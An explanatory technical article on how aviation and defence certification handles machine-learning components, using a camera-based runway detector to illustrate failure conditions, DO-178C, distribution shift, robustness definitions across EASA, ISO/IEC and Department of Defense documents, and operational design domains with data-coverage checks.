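# Robustness requirements for machine-learning components in aerospace and defence

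## How aircraft and military systems are approved, and why learned components are hard to approve

In aerospace and defence, a robustness requirement obliges a developer to show that a component keeps its required performance under abnormal, adverse or rare conditions. Engineers have written such requirements for structures, sensors and software for decades, but learned components are newer. A learned component gets its input-output behaviour from a model, which is a function that a training algorithm has fitted to data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from the helicopter and avionics industry, lists perception in poor visibility and flight-path prediction as jobs for which the industry wants learned components. Such a model can fail when the inputs it meets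 in flight differ from those its developers used in training and testing, and aviation's approval methods were not designed with that kind of failure in mind.

### A camera and a neural network on approach

An airliner on final approach might use a forward-facing camera that takes several images a second. A neural network, which is a function built from many layers of simple arithmetic, takes each image and returns the pixel positions of the runway's four corners. Conventional software then uses those positions, the runway's surveyed size and the camera's calibration to compute the aircraft's height, its distance from the runway, and its offset to the left or right of the centreline. A pilot may read the result on a display, or an autopilot may steer by it.

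The network can fail by returning nothing usable or, worse, by returning a plausible but false position. The crew or the system can notice the first failure, and the aircraft climbs away for another attempt. The second is harder to catch. If the network places the runway's four corners slightly too low in the image, the runway may seem to begin 300 metres nearer than it does. An aircraft following a standard three-degree descent towards this false runway flies about 16 metres too low all the way and reaches the ground 300 metres short. Sideways errors matter just as much. At a distance of two kilometres, a one-degree error in the runway's direction amounts to 35 metres, while half the width of a typical large runway is less than 25 metres.

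### Failure conditions and their tolerable frequencies

Civil safety assessors start from effects on the aircraft and work back to components. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for large aeroplanes, defines a failure condition as one that affects the aeroplane, its occupants or other people and is caused or contributed to by one or more failures or errors. The condition includes the flight phase and the weather. The more severe its effect, the rarer the condition must be. The last column of the table gives the matching development assurance level (DAL), explained below.

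| Failure condition | Typical effect | Tolerable average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people; crew too burdened to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; significantly more work for the crew; possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
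| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work | about 10⁻³ or less, for reference only | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none set | E |

In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition, however improbable that failure is. The FAA also treats the numbers as aids to engineering judgement, so a calculation that meets them is some evidence of compliance but may not be enough.

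The figure of 10⁻⁹, one occurrence in a billion flight hours, comes from rough estimates. When the British authority set safety standards for Concorde in the 1960s, it put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system causes together. Checking the sum over every hazard proved impractical, so the authority assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions per aeroplane and gave each an equal share. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) derives the same figure from a fleet's total flight hours. It multiplies 100 aircraft by 3,000 hours a year and 33 years of service to get about ten million hours, allows one occurrence in that time, and divides it among a hundred conditions. Both derivations assume a round figure of a hundred conditions,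 and recent fleets fly far more hours than Rushby's hundred aircraft.

Two details of the FAA's method affect the runway camera. If a failure condition can arise only in one phase of flight, the applicant may not average the risk over the hours of cruise. The limit then applies per flight, so the probability of a catastrophic error on approach must stay near one in a billion per flight. And when an aeroplane is designed for a particular kind of weather, the analysis should usually give that weather a probability of one, so an applicant who wants approval to land in fog has to assume that fog is present.

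### How a safety assessment assigns a level of rigour

Early in a project, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment. They list the functions of the aeroplane and its systems, ask what happens if each one stops or works incorrectly, and classify the effect by the grades in the table. They consider anything that reduces or worsens the effect, including the chance that the crew recognises the fault in time.

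How severe an error by the runway camera is depends on how the camera is used. If pilots can see the runway through the windscreen and the camera only adds a marker to a display, a false position might rank as major or less. If an autopilot lands the aircraft in fog using only the camera's output, the same false position is catastrophic. The rule against single failures would then require an independent source of position, however good the network is.

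The classification also fixes the DAL. Development assurance is the FAA's term for planned activities that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. An applicant can test a simple device in every one of its states, but exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical for a system with complex functions, so the applicant may rely on development assurance instead. How strict that assurance must be depends on the severity of a malfunction.

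Safety analysis works down from the aeroplane to its systems and their subsystems. At some level, according to Rushby, safety engineers stop analysing the inside of a component and instead write requirements that its implementation must satisfy. They treat airborne software this way.

### What DO-178C requires of software

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US body RTCA publishes and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues as ED-12C. It was published in December 2011 and regulators recognised it in 2013, according to *Explicate '78* (Holloway, 2015). The standard consists of objectives, and a higher DAL has more of them. For the previous edition, DO-178B, Rushby counts 28 objectives at Level D, 57 at Level C, 65 at Level B and 66 at Level A. People outside the development team must carry out some of these.

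Traceability comes first. Developers break the software's requirements into more detailed ones, link each of these to the code that implements it, and link both the requirement and the code to tests. A reviewer can then trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves.

The second device is structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised. Level A requires the strictest form, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, a warning might sound when the aircraft is low and either the landing gear or the flaps are up. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests satisfy MC/DC. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements and measure coverage on the code. Rushby points out that, besides ensuring thorough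 testing, this forces the requirements to be almost as detailed as the code and exposes code that no requirement explains, which might do something unintended.

DO-178C also divides tests by their inputs into two groups, which the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists under separate headings. Normal-range tests feed the software valid inputs, including values at the edges of the permitted range. Robustness tests feed it abnormal inputs, such as a number outside its range, a late or corrupted message, or a start-up after a power interruption. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, an article in Military & Aerospace Electronics, gives a similar description of civil practice and includes equipment failures and degraded sensor data among the abnormal conditions.

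For ordinary software, an engineer can usually define abnormal inputs in advance, such as an altitude of minus 40,000 feet. This is harder for camera images. A photograph of a runway under fresh snow contains only valid pixel values, arrives on time and passes every format check, but it may still be unlike anything in the training data.

### A level is not a failure rate

Conventional software certification does not assign software a failure probability. Although the table puts Level A beside 10⁻⁹, nothing in DO-178C supports the conclusion that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The standard explicitly warns that developing software to a level does not assign it a failure rate, and that safety assessors cannot use the levels as they use hardware failure rates.

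The difference arises because a valve or a circuit board wears out or breaks at a rate that engineers can estimate from many identical copies, while software does not wear out. Software fails when an input triggers a mistake that every copy in the fleet shares.

Failure conditions have tolerable rates, but the objectives for software concern correctness, and higher levels require more evidence of it. This creates what Rushby calls a conundrum, because it is unclear why more evidence of correctness should make failure rarer. The answer he favours, which builds on earlier work by other researchers, is that assurance raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. Software can meet its written requirements and still be imperfect in this sense, because the requirements may be wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of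 2018 and 2019, for example, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from one sensor, much as its designers had specified.

As of 2011, Rushby reported, no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error. He took this as a sign that the approach works, but he also partly credited factors outside the standard: honest accident investigation, slow change between generations of aircraft, and experienced firms with a culture of safety. Learned components do not yet have a comparable history.

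### How military approval differs

Armed forces approve their own aircraft and weapons. Many programmes borrow civil standards such as DO-178C, but the decision rests on developmental testing, operational testing and formal acceptance of the remaining risks. In developmental testing, engineers measure whether the system meets its specification, usually under controlled conditions and while the design can still change. In operational testing, soldiers, sailors or aircrew like those who will use the system try it in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, to find out whether it helps them do their job. A system can pass the first and fail the second, for instance because dust or a hurried operator defeats a sensor that worked well on the range. Safety engineers then describe the risks that remain, and a named official or commander decides whether to accept them. In the United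 States, the more serious the risk, the more senior the person who must accept it. Civil passengers have no say in the risks of a flight, and the regulator holds every airliner to the same minimum safety standard, but a commander may accept a higher chance of losing an aircraft because the mission, or the danger of going without the system, seems to justify it.

### How developers train, validate and test a network

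A neural network contains a large number of adjustable values, its weights, often millions of them. For the runway camera, developers collect images of approaches and label each with the true positions of the four corners. Training then searches for weights that make the average error small:

L(w) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the i-th of N images, yᵢ gives the true corner positions in that image, w is all the network's weights, and f(xᵢ; w) gives the positions the network returns. For each weight, the algorithm works out whether a small increase would raise or lower L. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers L, and repeats these steps many thousands of times.

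Developers divide the images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network's weights, and the validation set to compare versions of the network and decide when to stop training. (In aviation, "validation" instead means checking that requirements are correct and complete.) They keep the test set aside until the end, because only images that have influenced no decision give a fair estimate of the error on new ones.

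The NASA researcher Guillaume Brat warns that training and test data can easily overlap when they come from video. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so if developers randomly split the frames of one recording between training and testing, the network is tested on near-copies of its training images and scores far too well. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat reports that his group avoided this overlap by splitting its recordings into blocks of time and discarding the frames at the edges of the test blocks. This method does not make the recordings representative of future flights. Brat names runway identification as a task in which developers cannot assume that images in use will statistically match the training and test data.

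### Why the weights trace to no requirement

A reviewer cannot trace an individual weight in the trained network to a specific requirement. The training algorithm sets all the weights together to reduce the average error, and any one of them may affect the result for every image, whatever the airport or weather. The requirement to locate the runway within a given number of metres applies to the network as a whole. Below that level, nobody has written down what a runway looks like, and the labelled images take the place of detailed requirements.

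Structural coverage also fails for neural networks. Coverage is informative when software has branches that some inputs reach and others miss. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. Full coverage therefore no longer proves that the requirements are detailed or that the component has no unintended behaviour, which are the two side benefits Rushby identified.

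Industry and regulators reached a common view of these problems fairly early. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE reviewed the existing standards and published a statement of concerns in April 2021. The statement is numbered ER-022 in Europe and AIR6988 in the United States, where SAE International published it as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The committee's later briefing to the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes three differences between conventional engineering and machine learning. Conventional engineering starts from knowledge stated as requirements, whereas machine learning starts from data. People design conventional software so that others can understand and audit it, but they cannot directly understand or audit a trained model. Source code traces to functional requirements,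 while the detailed design that training produces does not.

The statement's concerns run wider than traceability. In the summary by Bezzecchi and colleagues, they include:

- whether the training data are sufficient, since gaps in them can lead to unintended behaviour;
- the difficulty of predicting and detecting such behaviour with conventional verification;
- the difficulty that designers and users have in interpreting what a model does;
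- the connection of a model, whose performance developers describe in probabilities, to conventional systems that expect deterministic inputs.

The runway example illustrates the last of these concerns. The software that converts four runway corners into a position will compute a precise answer from any four points, including wrong ones, and an autopilot using that position cannot detect the error unless the designers add a way to do so.

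The statement establishes that the old evidence does not carry over to learned components, but it does not show that they are unsafe. A network might locate runways more reliably than any hand-written program and still leave an applicant with no acceptable evidence to submit. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the statement concludes only that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. System-level safety assessment still largely applies, as do the standards for the software and hardware that run the finished model. The gap between them is in the data and the training, and the same committee has been drafting a standard, ED-324 / ARP6983, to fill it.

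## What robustness, stability, generalisation and distribution shift mean

A network's test results show how it behaves on images like those in the test set, but the images it receives in service may differ. Engineers discuss this problem using four terms that are easy to confuse. Distribution shift is a difference between two sets of data, whereas generalisation, stability and robustness are properties of a model. A model can have one of these properties and lack another.

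### Types of distribution shift

Let x be an image and y the right answer for it, which for the runway camera means the true pixel positions of the four corners. P(x, y) is the probability distribution behind the test images and their labels, and Q(x, y) is the distribution that the camera meets in operation. Distribution shift means that P and Q differ. If ℓ(f(x), y) measures how wrong the network's answer f(x) is, a test estimates the average error under P:

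R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)]

In service, the relevant quantity is R_Q(f), the same average taken over Q. A larger test set brings the estimate closer to R_P(f) but does not change the difference between R_P(f) and R_Q(f). That difference can be favourable, for instance if the developers tested in worse weather than the fleet meets, but nobody can tell from the test set alone whether it is.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays the same: P(x) ≠ Q(x), but P(y|x) = Q(y|x). For example, developers might collect most of their images in summer and sell the system to an airline that flies through northern winters. Snowy images become more common, but the correct corners in any given image stay the same. Sometimes only the proportions of different kinds of input change. ISO/IEC (2025), a draft standard on statistical testing of neural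 networks, gives the example of a speech recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women. Its measured performance can change if 80% of its users are men.

In label shift, the frequencies of the answers change, but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same (P(y) ≠ Q(y), but P(x|y) = Q(x|y)). Suppose the network can also report that no runway is in view. It misses 1% of visible runways and reports a runway in 2% of images that contain none. If 5% of the test images contain no runway, about one in 940 of its runway reports is false. If crews then switch the system on earlier, so that half of the images contain no runway, about one in 50 is false, although neither error rate has changed.

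Concept shift is a change in the right answer for the same input, so P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x). An airport might close the first 300 metres of a runway for repairs and notify pilots before workers have changed any markings. The camera image is unchanged, but the usable runway now begins 300 metres further on. A network that returns the old runway corners would guide the aircraft onto the closed section.

The remedy depends on the type of shift. Developers can address covariate shift by collecting images of the new conditions. For label shift, they can often adjust how readily the network reports a runway, provided they know how often a runway is now visible. Under concept shift, training on more images with the old labels only reinforces the wrong answer. The type of shift depends on what the system receives as input. If it received the closure notice along with the image, the right answer would again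 follow from the input. Real changes often mix the types. Winter, for example, brings both snow and more approaches on which cloud hides the runway.

### Measured losses under natural shift

Natural distribution shift comes from changes in weather, location and equipment, and from changes over time, without anyone trying to mislead the network. How much accuracy a network loses as a result has to be measured.

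CLIP is a type of model that learns from very large numbers of captioned images on the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford and colleagues, 2021) compared it with a conventional network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Both classified 76.2% of the usual ImageNet test images correctly, but on photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, CLIP scored 72.3% and the conventional network 32.6%. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2025) examined a similar advantage on images in different styles. The researchers built one large training set of natural photographs and another of renditions such as drawings, then measured how well CLIP models trained on them handled styles absent from their training. A significant part of the advantage came from training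 images in the same style as the test images. Runway cameras do not have to interpret drawings, but the result suggests that a very large data set helps largely because it already contains the "new" conditions.

An older benchmark is closer to the runway problem because its shifts involve unfamiliar cameras and places. In *WILDS* (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to identify animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. The networks scored 47 out of 100 on new days at the same cameras and 31 at cameras in other locations, on a measure that combines missed and false identifications and weighs all species equally. They also trained networks to detect tumour tissue in microscope images. Accuracy was 93.2% on held-out images from the training hospitals and 70.3% on images from a new hospital, with differences of several points between training runs.

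These figures do not apply directly to a runway camera, and the 2021 networks are now outdated. But the hospital result shows that a test set can be properly separate from the training set and still fail to reveal a loss of more than 20 points, because both sets come from the same places. Testing the runway camera on different flights into the same airports would be the equivalent mistake.

### Generalisation, stability and robustness as separate properties

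EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, defines all three terms in the glossary of its concept paper on machine learning, currently at Issue 2. Generalisation is the ability of a learning algorithm to produce models that perform well on unseen data in operation. EASA adds that the unseen data come from the same distribution as the training data, and this addition takes distribution shift out of the definition. The generalisation gap is then

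G(f) = R_P(f) − R̂(f)

where R̂(f) is the average error on the data used in development. The ISO/IEC draft uses "generalize" more loosely, for performance on data from a statistically different distribution. An applicant who claims good generalisation has to say which of the two is meant.

For the stability of a model, EASA gives a formula:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

If two images x and x′ differ by less than δ, the two outputs differ by less than ε. For the runway camera, δ might allow every pixel to change by two brightness levels out of 256, and ε might let each corner move by one pixel. The formula does not compare either output with the correct answer y. EASA also uses "stability" for learning algorithms, where it means that small changes to the training data do not change the resulting model much. Evidence for one kind of stability is not evidence for the other.

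Some changes in the input should change the output, so more stability is not always better. When the aircraft drifts left, for example, the runway moves in the image and the network's output has to change accordingly. ISO/IEC (2023), a standard on mathematical proof for neural networks, therefore defines sensitivity as well as stability. Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the input changes. Developers have to know which input changes should affect the output before they can require stability.

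Robustness concerns required performance under difficult conditions. If C is a list of such conditions, τ is the largest acceptable error and R_c(f) is the average error in condition c, a simple robustness requirement reads:

R_c(f) ≤ τ for every c in C

Snow has to meet the limit by itself here, so good results in clear weather cannot compensate for bad results in snow.

A network can have one of these properties and lack another. If its predicted corners are off by 2.0 pixels on average in development and by 2.1 pixels on new flights from the same distribution, it generalises well. It may still be unstable, because there may be faint patterns, invisible to a pilot, that move a predicted corner 60 pixels when someone adds them to an image. Camera noise almost never produces those exact patterns, so they barely affect the average error.

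A network can also be stable and wrong. In the extreme case, a network that returns the same four runway corners for every image is perfectly stable, because no change to the input changes its output. Its generalisation gap is also close to zero, because its error is equally large on training data and new data. More realistically, a network might be trained on labels that all place the start of the runway 300 metres too near. Small changes to the image would change its output only slightly, but the output would always be dangerously wrong.

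Finally, a network may withstand noise but fail on snow. Noise changes each pixel by a few levels in random directions, which leaves the edges of the runway visible. Snow brightens the dark pavement by a hundred levels or more and removes the contrast between the runway and the grass. This change is far larger than any δ that developers would choose for noise, so a stability result for noise does not apply to snow.

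### Edge cases and corner cases

EASA calls a situation an edge case if it is rare in one parameter of the operational design domain (ODD), the written set of conditions in which a learned component must work. Snow on the runway might be one. A corner case is rare in each of at least two parameters, such as snow on an unusually narrow runway. Both definitions depend on how often a situation occurs rather than how difficult it is, so snow is an edge case for a camera used mostly in Spain but an ordinary condition for one used in Finland.

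EASA's definition of a corner case does not cover rare combinations of conditions that are common on their own. For example, wet runways and approaches with the sun low ahead are both common, but they seldom occur together, and when they do, glare can cover the runway. It is more useful to call any rare combination a corner case, even if each condition is common.

An average failure rate can hide poor performance in rare cases. If the network fails on 0.5% of ordinary images and 20% of snowy ones, and one image in a hundred shows snow, the overall failure rate is about 0.7%. A developer who looks only at that figure would see little wrong. EASA asks for data sets to be both representative and complete. These properties are in tension here, because a representative data set resembles the distribution of inputs in operation and so contains little snow, while a complete one sufficiently covers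 the whole ODD, including snow.

### How the documents define robustness

DO-178C defines robustness as the extent to which software continues to operate correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. EASA calls a system robust if it maintains its level of performance under "all foreseeable conditions". EASA divides the robustness of a learned component into generalisation and robustness in adverse conditions. These conditions are edge and corner cases, out-of-distribution cases, adversarial cases and singular points, where a mathematical function is not well behaved.

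ISO/IEC (2021), an overview of robustness assessment for neural networks, replaces "all foreseeable conditions" with "any circumstances". According to a note, this phrase refers mainly to changes in input data but does not exclude hardware failure. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines robustness as the ability to avoid unacceptably poor performance regardless of inputs or mission context.

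| Document | What the system or component must do | Under which conditions | Do conditions outside the declared domain count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Continue to operate correctly | Abnormal inputs and conditions | Yes for invalid inputs, though the standard has no ODD |
| EASA, Issue 2 | Maintain its level of performance | All foreseeable conditions | Unclear |
| ISO/IEC, 2021 overview | Maintain its level of performance | Any circumstances | Yes |
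| ISO/IEC, 2023 standard | Keep stated properties, such as stability | Natural or adversarial changes in the domain | No |
| ISO/IEC, 2025 draft | Maintain its level of performance | Any circumstances | Yes, as a separate property |
| Department of Defense, 2025 | Avoid unacceptably poor performance | Any inputs or mission context | Yes |

A network can meet one of the two definitions, "maintain its level" and "avoid unacceptably poor performance", and fail the other. One of the tests in the ISO/IEC draft measures performance in expected and unexpected conditions and counts a system as robust if the drop stays below a threshold fixed in advance. Suppose network A locates the runway accurately enough in 99% of clear images and 95% of hazy ones, while network B manages 80% and 79%. Only B is robust if the permitted drop is two points, but only A passes if the requirement is a minimum of 90%.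 The minimum matters more for an aircraft, so a safety assessor needs the performance figures themselves as well as the drop.

These definitions may still change. EASA (2026) put a proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper out for comment until 12 August 2026, and the ISO/IEC text of December 2025 is also a draft for review and comment.

### Whether conditions outside the domain count

The documents disagree most about conditions that the developers never declared. At one extreme, the 2023 ISO/IEC standard calls robustness "inseparable from the domain" in which a network operates. On this view, a network can achieve its goal only on appropriate inputs, and a property proved over a domain is not guaranteed outside it. At the other, the Department of Defense makes no exception for any input. A military tester has a reason to prefer that wording, because an opponent may fight outside the declared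 conditions.

EASA's position lies between them. It defines "foreseeable conditions" as the full environment in which a system is assumed to operate, including non-normal and emergency conditions, but says the learned component can be expected to operate nominally only while the conditions of the ODD hold. Yet its list of adverse conditions includes out-of-distribution cases, which it defines by comparison with the training data rather than the ODD. The component clearly has to perform on an image that is unlike anything in the training data but still inside the ODD. EASA leaves open whether the component has to meet any requirement for an image outside both.

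The ISO/IEC draft divides robustness into two kinds. In-domain robustness concerns special conditions within the intended domain, including rare events. Out-of-distribution robustness concerns inputs or conditions that typically occur outside it. The draft's example is a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany. Its developers may test it on Austrian German without promising that it will work, because users benefit from knowing how it behaves there. The draft is inconsistent about the boundary between the two kinds. It treats a change in proportions alone as out-of-distribution, but it describes robustness to distribution shift under the heading of in-domain assessment.

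Much of the disagreement goes away once a requirement states what the component must do inside and outside the ODD. The runway camera must locate the runway accurately inside the ODD. Outside it, the camera must not give a plausible but false position, and giving none may well be enough. Conventional software already works this way when it rejects an impossible altitude instead of correcting it. The ISO/IEC draft also accepts that a system may achieve robustness by detecting a disturbance and handing control to an operator. Even the Department of Defense's definition makes sense on this reading, since a camera that stops giving a position in time for the crew to climb away has not performed unacceptably. Rejecting bad input is the hard part for a camera, because a strange image still passes every format check.

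### Hard cases

A mechanic replaces the camera with another of the same model. The ODD is unchanged, so the system should still work. The new lens may be slightly sharper or render colours a little differently, which is a covariate shift, and a stability result may cover it if the difference is small enough. A different fault arises if the new camera points 0.2 degrees away from its intended direction. The network may still find the corners perfectly in the image, but at two kilometres the computed sideways position is wrong by 7 metres. The system is then not robust even though the network is, which is a reason to write the requirement for both.

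Repainting a runway may only brighten its markings, which is another covariate shift inside the ODD. If workers paint a new threshold, the correct answer changes, but so does the image. A network that has learned to read threshold markings can follow the change, but one that has learned to find the end of the pavement cannot. If the paint and pavement always ended together in the data, the old test results would not show which of the two the network had learned.

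An airport absent from the data is still inside the ODD if the ODD describes runways by width, slope and lighting instead of listing airports by name. Images of that airport are probably out-of-distribution by EASA's definition, because data from a different environment usually are, but the ISO/IEC draft would treat them as in-domain. If the developers intend the system for any suitable airport, they should treat two million images from 40 airports as a sample of 40 when they assess how well it generalises to new airports.

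Smoke from a forest fire is harder to classify when the requirements don't mention it. Visibility, daylight and runway size may all lie within their declared ranges, so the requirements as written oblige the camera to work. EASA calls such data a novelty, meaning that it lies inside the ODD as written but would lie outside it if the developers had described the conditions properly with at least one more parameter. An outlier lies outside the range of a parameter that already exists. The term "novelty" implies that the description of the domain is at fault, but the applicant must still meet EASA's definition of robustness, because fires near airports are foreseeable. The Department of Defense's definition covers any input, so the omission makes no difference to it.

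Patterns placed by an adversary are a separate problem. EASA gives the example of an image projected onto a runway that causes a landing aid to warn the pilot of an object that is not there. EASA lists adversarial cases among the adverse conditions, while the ISO/IEC draft places them inside the domain and describes them as slight perturbations designed to cause a wrong response. The Department of Defense also considers physical objects, such as appliqués and camouflage that defeat image recognition without confusing a person. A pattern 20 metres across on the ground can change hundreds of pixels by large amounts, so it may fall outside the small δ of a stability requirement, as snow does.

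The more fundamental difference between natural and adversarial change is how the distribution Q arises. Weather does not depend on the network's weaknesses, so a failure that requires an exceptional combination of light and cloud is rare, which reduces the risk. An adversary who has studied the network chooses Q to exploit its faults. A pattern that would occur naturally once in a billion flights can appear on every approach to one airport for as long as the adversary keeps it there. The tolerable frequencies in a civil safety assessment do not directly apply to such an event, and a low failure rate on randomly drawn images is not evidence that it will not occur.

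## The operational design domain: stating where the component must work

Testing the runway camera in "all foreseeable conditions" requires a written description of those conditions. EASA asks applicants to provide one at two levels. The operational domain (OD) gives the conditions for the whole system. It is part of the concept of operations, which explains who will use the system, for which tasks and within which limits. The operational design domain (ODD) refines the OD for the learned component, in enough detail for developers to use it to choose their data. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the car industry instead uses "ODD" for the system-level description.

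### An ODD for the runway camera

An ODD specifies a range and a distribution for each parameter. It also records where the range of one parameter depends on the value of another. EASA's guidance gives the example of a visual landing system, built by the company Daedalean, that is similar to the runway camera. At system level, EASA lists altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. For the component, it adds brightness and contrast, which describe the camera's images rather than the flight.

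The refinement also translates pilots' terms into terms that matter for an image. Time of day affects the network mainly through the position of the sun, which also depends on the date, the latitude and the direction of the runway. "Weather" becomes visibility and the state of the runway surface. EASA asks applicants to trace each ODD parameter back to its counterpart in the OD, if it has one. A short ODD for the runway camera might look like this, with illustrative figures:

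| Parameter | Range | Expected distribution in service | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 300 m to 5 km | Even, as speed is almost constant | None |
| Vertical deviation from the 3° path | Up to 0.5° either way | Mostly near zero | None |
| Sideways deviation | Up to 2° either way | Mostly near zero | At most 1° within 1 km |
| Runway width | 30 to 60 m | From the airports served | None |
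| Runway slope | Up to 2% either way | From the airports served | None |
| Sun elevation | 5° to 75° | From the timetable | Latitude, date and hour |
| Sun direction relative to the runway | 0° to 180° | From the timetable | Sun elevation, runway direction |
| Visibility | 3 to 50 km | From weather records | At least the distance to the runway |
| Runway surface | Dry, damp, wet, patchy snow, full snow | From weather records | Season and airport |
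| Average image brightness | 40 to 220 out of 255 | From recorded flights | Sun, visibility and surface |

Height needs no row of its own, because the distance and the vertical deviation determine it.

The ODD may be narrower than the OD. An operator might want to use the landing system whenever visibility exceeds 1.5 km, while the network performs well enough only above 3 km. The ODD then covers only visibility above 3 km, and the designers need another source of position for visibility between 1.5 and 3 km. In exceptional cases, EASA allows a wider range in the ODD than in the OD if this improves the model. Developers might include approaches 3° off the centreline, for example, so that the data extend beyond the limit of permitted flight.

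EASA expects developers to revise the ODD repeatedly and suggests that they could stop once the component meets its performance requirements. The risk is that a developer could meet those requirements by removing from the ODD the conditions in which the network fails. Removing them is safe only if the system can recognise those conditions in flight and rely on something other than the network.

EASA states what an ODD must contain but prescribes neither a format nor a method for writing one. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have proposed both. In the master's thesis *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, Werner (2025) based a tabular format on ISO 34503, a standard for automated driving. Werner and colleagues set out five steps: write the concept of operations, define the operational domain (OD), break the system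 down into functions, define the ODD, and choose the component's architecture and inputs. Breaking the system down into functions identifies what the model does, and therefore which system-level conditions can affect it.

Werner and colleagues applied their framework to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress a table of precomputed advice, because such tables are hard to store on certified avionics hardware. The resulting operational design domain was more detailed than earlier ones for the same task, but that does not prove it is complete. They say the framework meets only some of EASA's objectives and cannot support a full assurance case.

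### Four checks on the data

Developers then have to show that their data fit the ODD. EASA's objective DM-07 covers this, and its anticipated means of compliance include several ways to assess whether the data are complete and representative. EASA expects applicants to judge completeness case by case, using several methods and a good deal of expert work. This expectation draws on MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning.

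The most direct way to check data coverage is to divide each parameter's range into intervals and count the data points in each combination of intervals, called a cell or hypercube. An empty cell shows a gap in the data. Two hundred near-identical frames from one approach can fill a cell, so developers should also count separate approaches and airports. Wide intervals can hide gaps too. If one interval for sun elevation runs from 5° to 20°, images taken at 18° can fill it without including the worst glare, which occurs when the sun is lower.

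Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a data set varies most, and developers can plot the data along the first two or three of them. EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly and treats clusters and empty spaces as possible signs of incomplete data. But a projection can hide a hole in the data. For example, points spread over the surface of a hollow ball fill a complete disc when projected onto a plane. The plot may also not show that snowy images are missing, because a few of them would add little to the overall variation. Some empty spaces are correct, because the dependences in the ODD rule out certain combinations.

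To assess representativeness, developers can compare the distribution of a parameter in the data with its expected distribution in service. EASA names several goodness-of-fit tests for this. One of them, the chi-square test, compares the observed count Oᵢ in each category with the expected count Eᵢ:

χ² = Σᵢ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

Suppose 1% of approaches should have snow, and a data set of 1,000 approaches contains four snowy ones instead of ten. Then χ² = 36/10 + 36/990 ≈ 3.64, which is below the 3.84 threshold for a mismatch at the usual 5% level, so the data set passes with less than half the expected snow. Testing each parameter separately also fails to detect missing combinations. If wet runways and low sun each occur on a fifth of approaches, a data set can match both proportions without containing any approach that has both. EASA warns that such parameters may be too shallow for images,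 because nobody can codify every possible background.

The fourth method can work on the images directly. A discriminator D takes a data set and returns the probability that it is in-distribution. EASA requires D to return a high probability for in-distribution sets and a low one for out-of-distribution sets. Developers can check both requirements without labelling any images. The Daedalean example uses ODIN, a published detection method. Rejection is harder to check because the developers have to supply the out-of-distribution sets. They can show that D rejects night images or pictures of motorways, but not that it rejects kinds of images they never thought of. D may also accept a set of 100,000 images that lacks only snow, since almost all of the set looks as it should.

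Developers can reconcile completeness with representativeness by measuring the error r_c separately in each cell c, on as many images as they can obtain, and weighting it by q_c, the share of images in service that fall in that cell:

R_Q(f) ≈ Σ_c q_c · r_c

In the earlier snow example, the result is about 0.7% however many snowy images the test set contains. Extra snowy images only make the estimate of the failure rate on snow more precise. The formula assumes that the test images in each cell resemble those the camera will capture in that cell in service.

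### How many cases cover the domain

Ten parameters with five intervals each make 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cells. During one approach, the aircraft passes through all five distance intervals, but the runway, the weather and the sun hardly change. If the aircraft also stays close to the correct path, the approach fills five cells. Filling every cell would then take 5⁹, or about two million, approaches, each with a different combination of the other nine parameters.

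Combinatorial testing reduces this number by requiring only that every combination of values for any two, or any three, of the ten parameters occur in at least one test case.

| What the test cases must include | Combinations | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every interval of each parameter | 50 | 5 |
| Every combination for each pair of parameters | 1,125 | 25 to 50 |
| Every combination for each triple of parameters | 15,000 | 125 to about 1,200 |
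| Every combination of all ten | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

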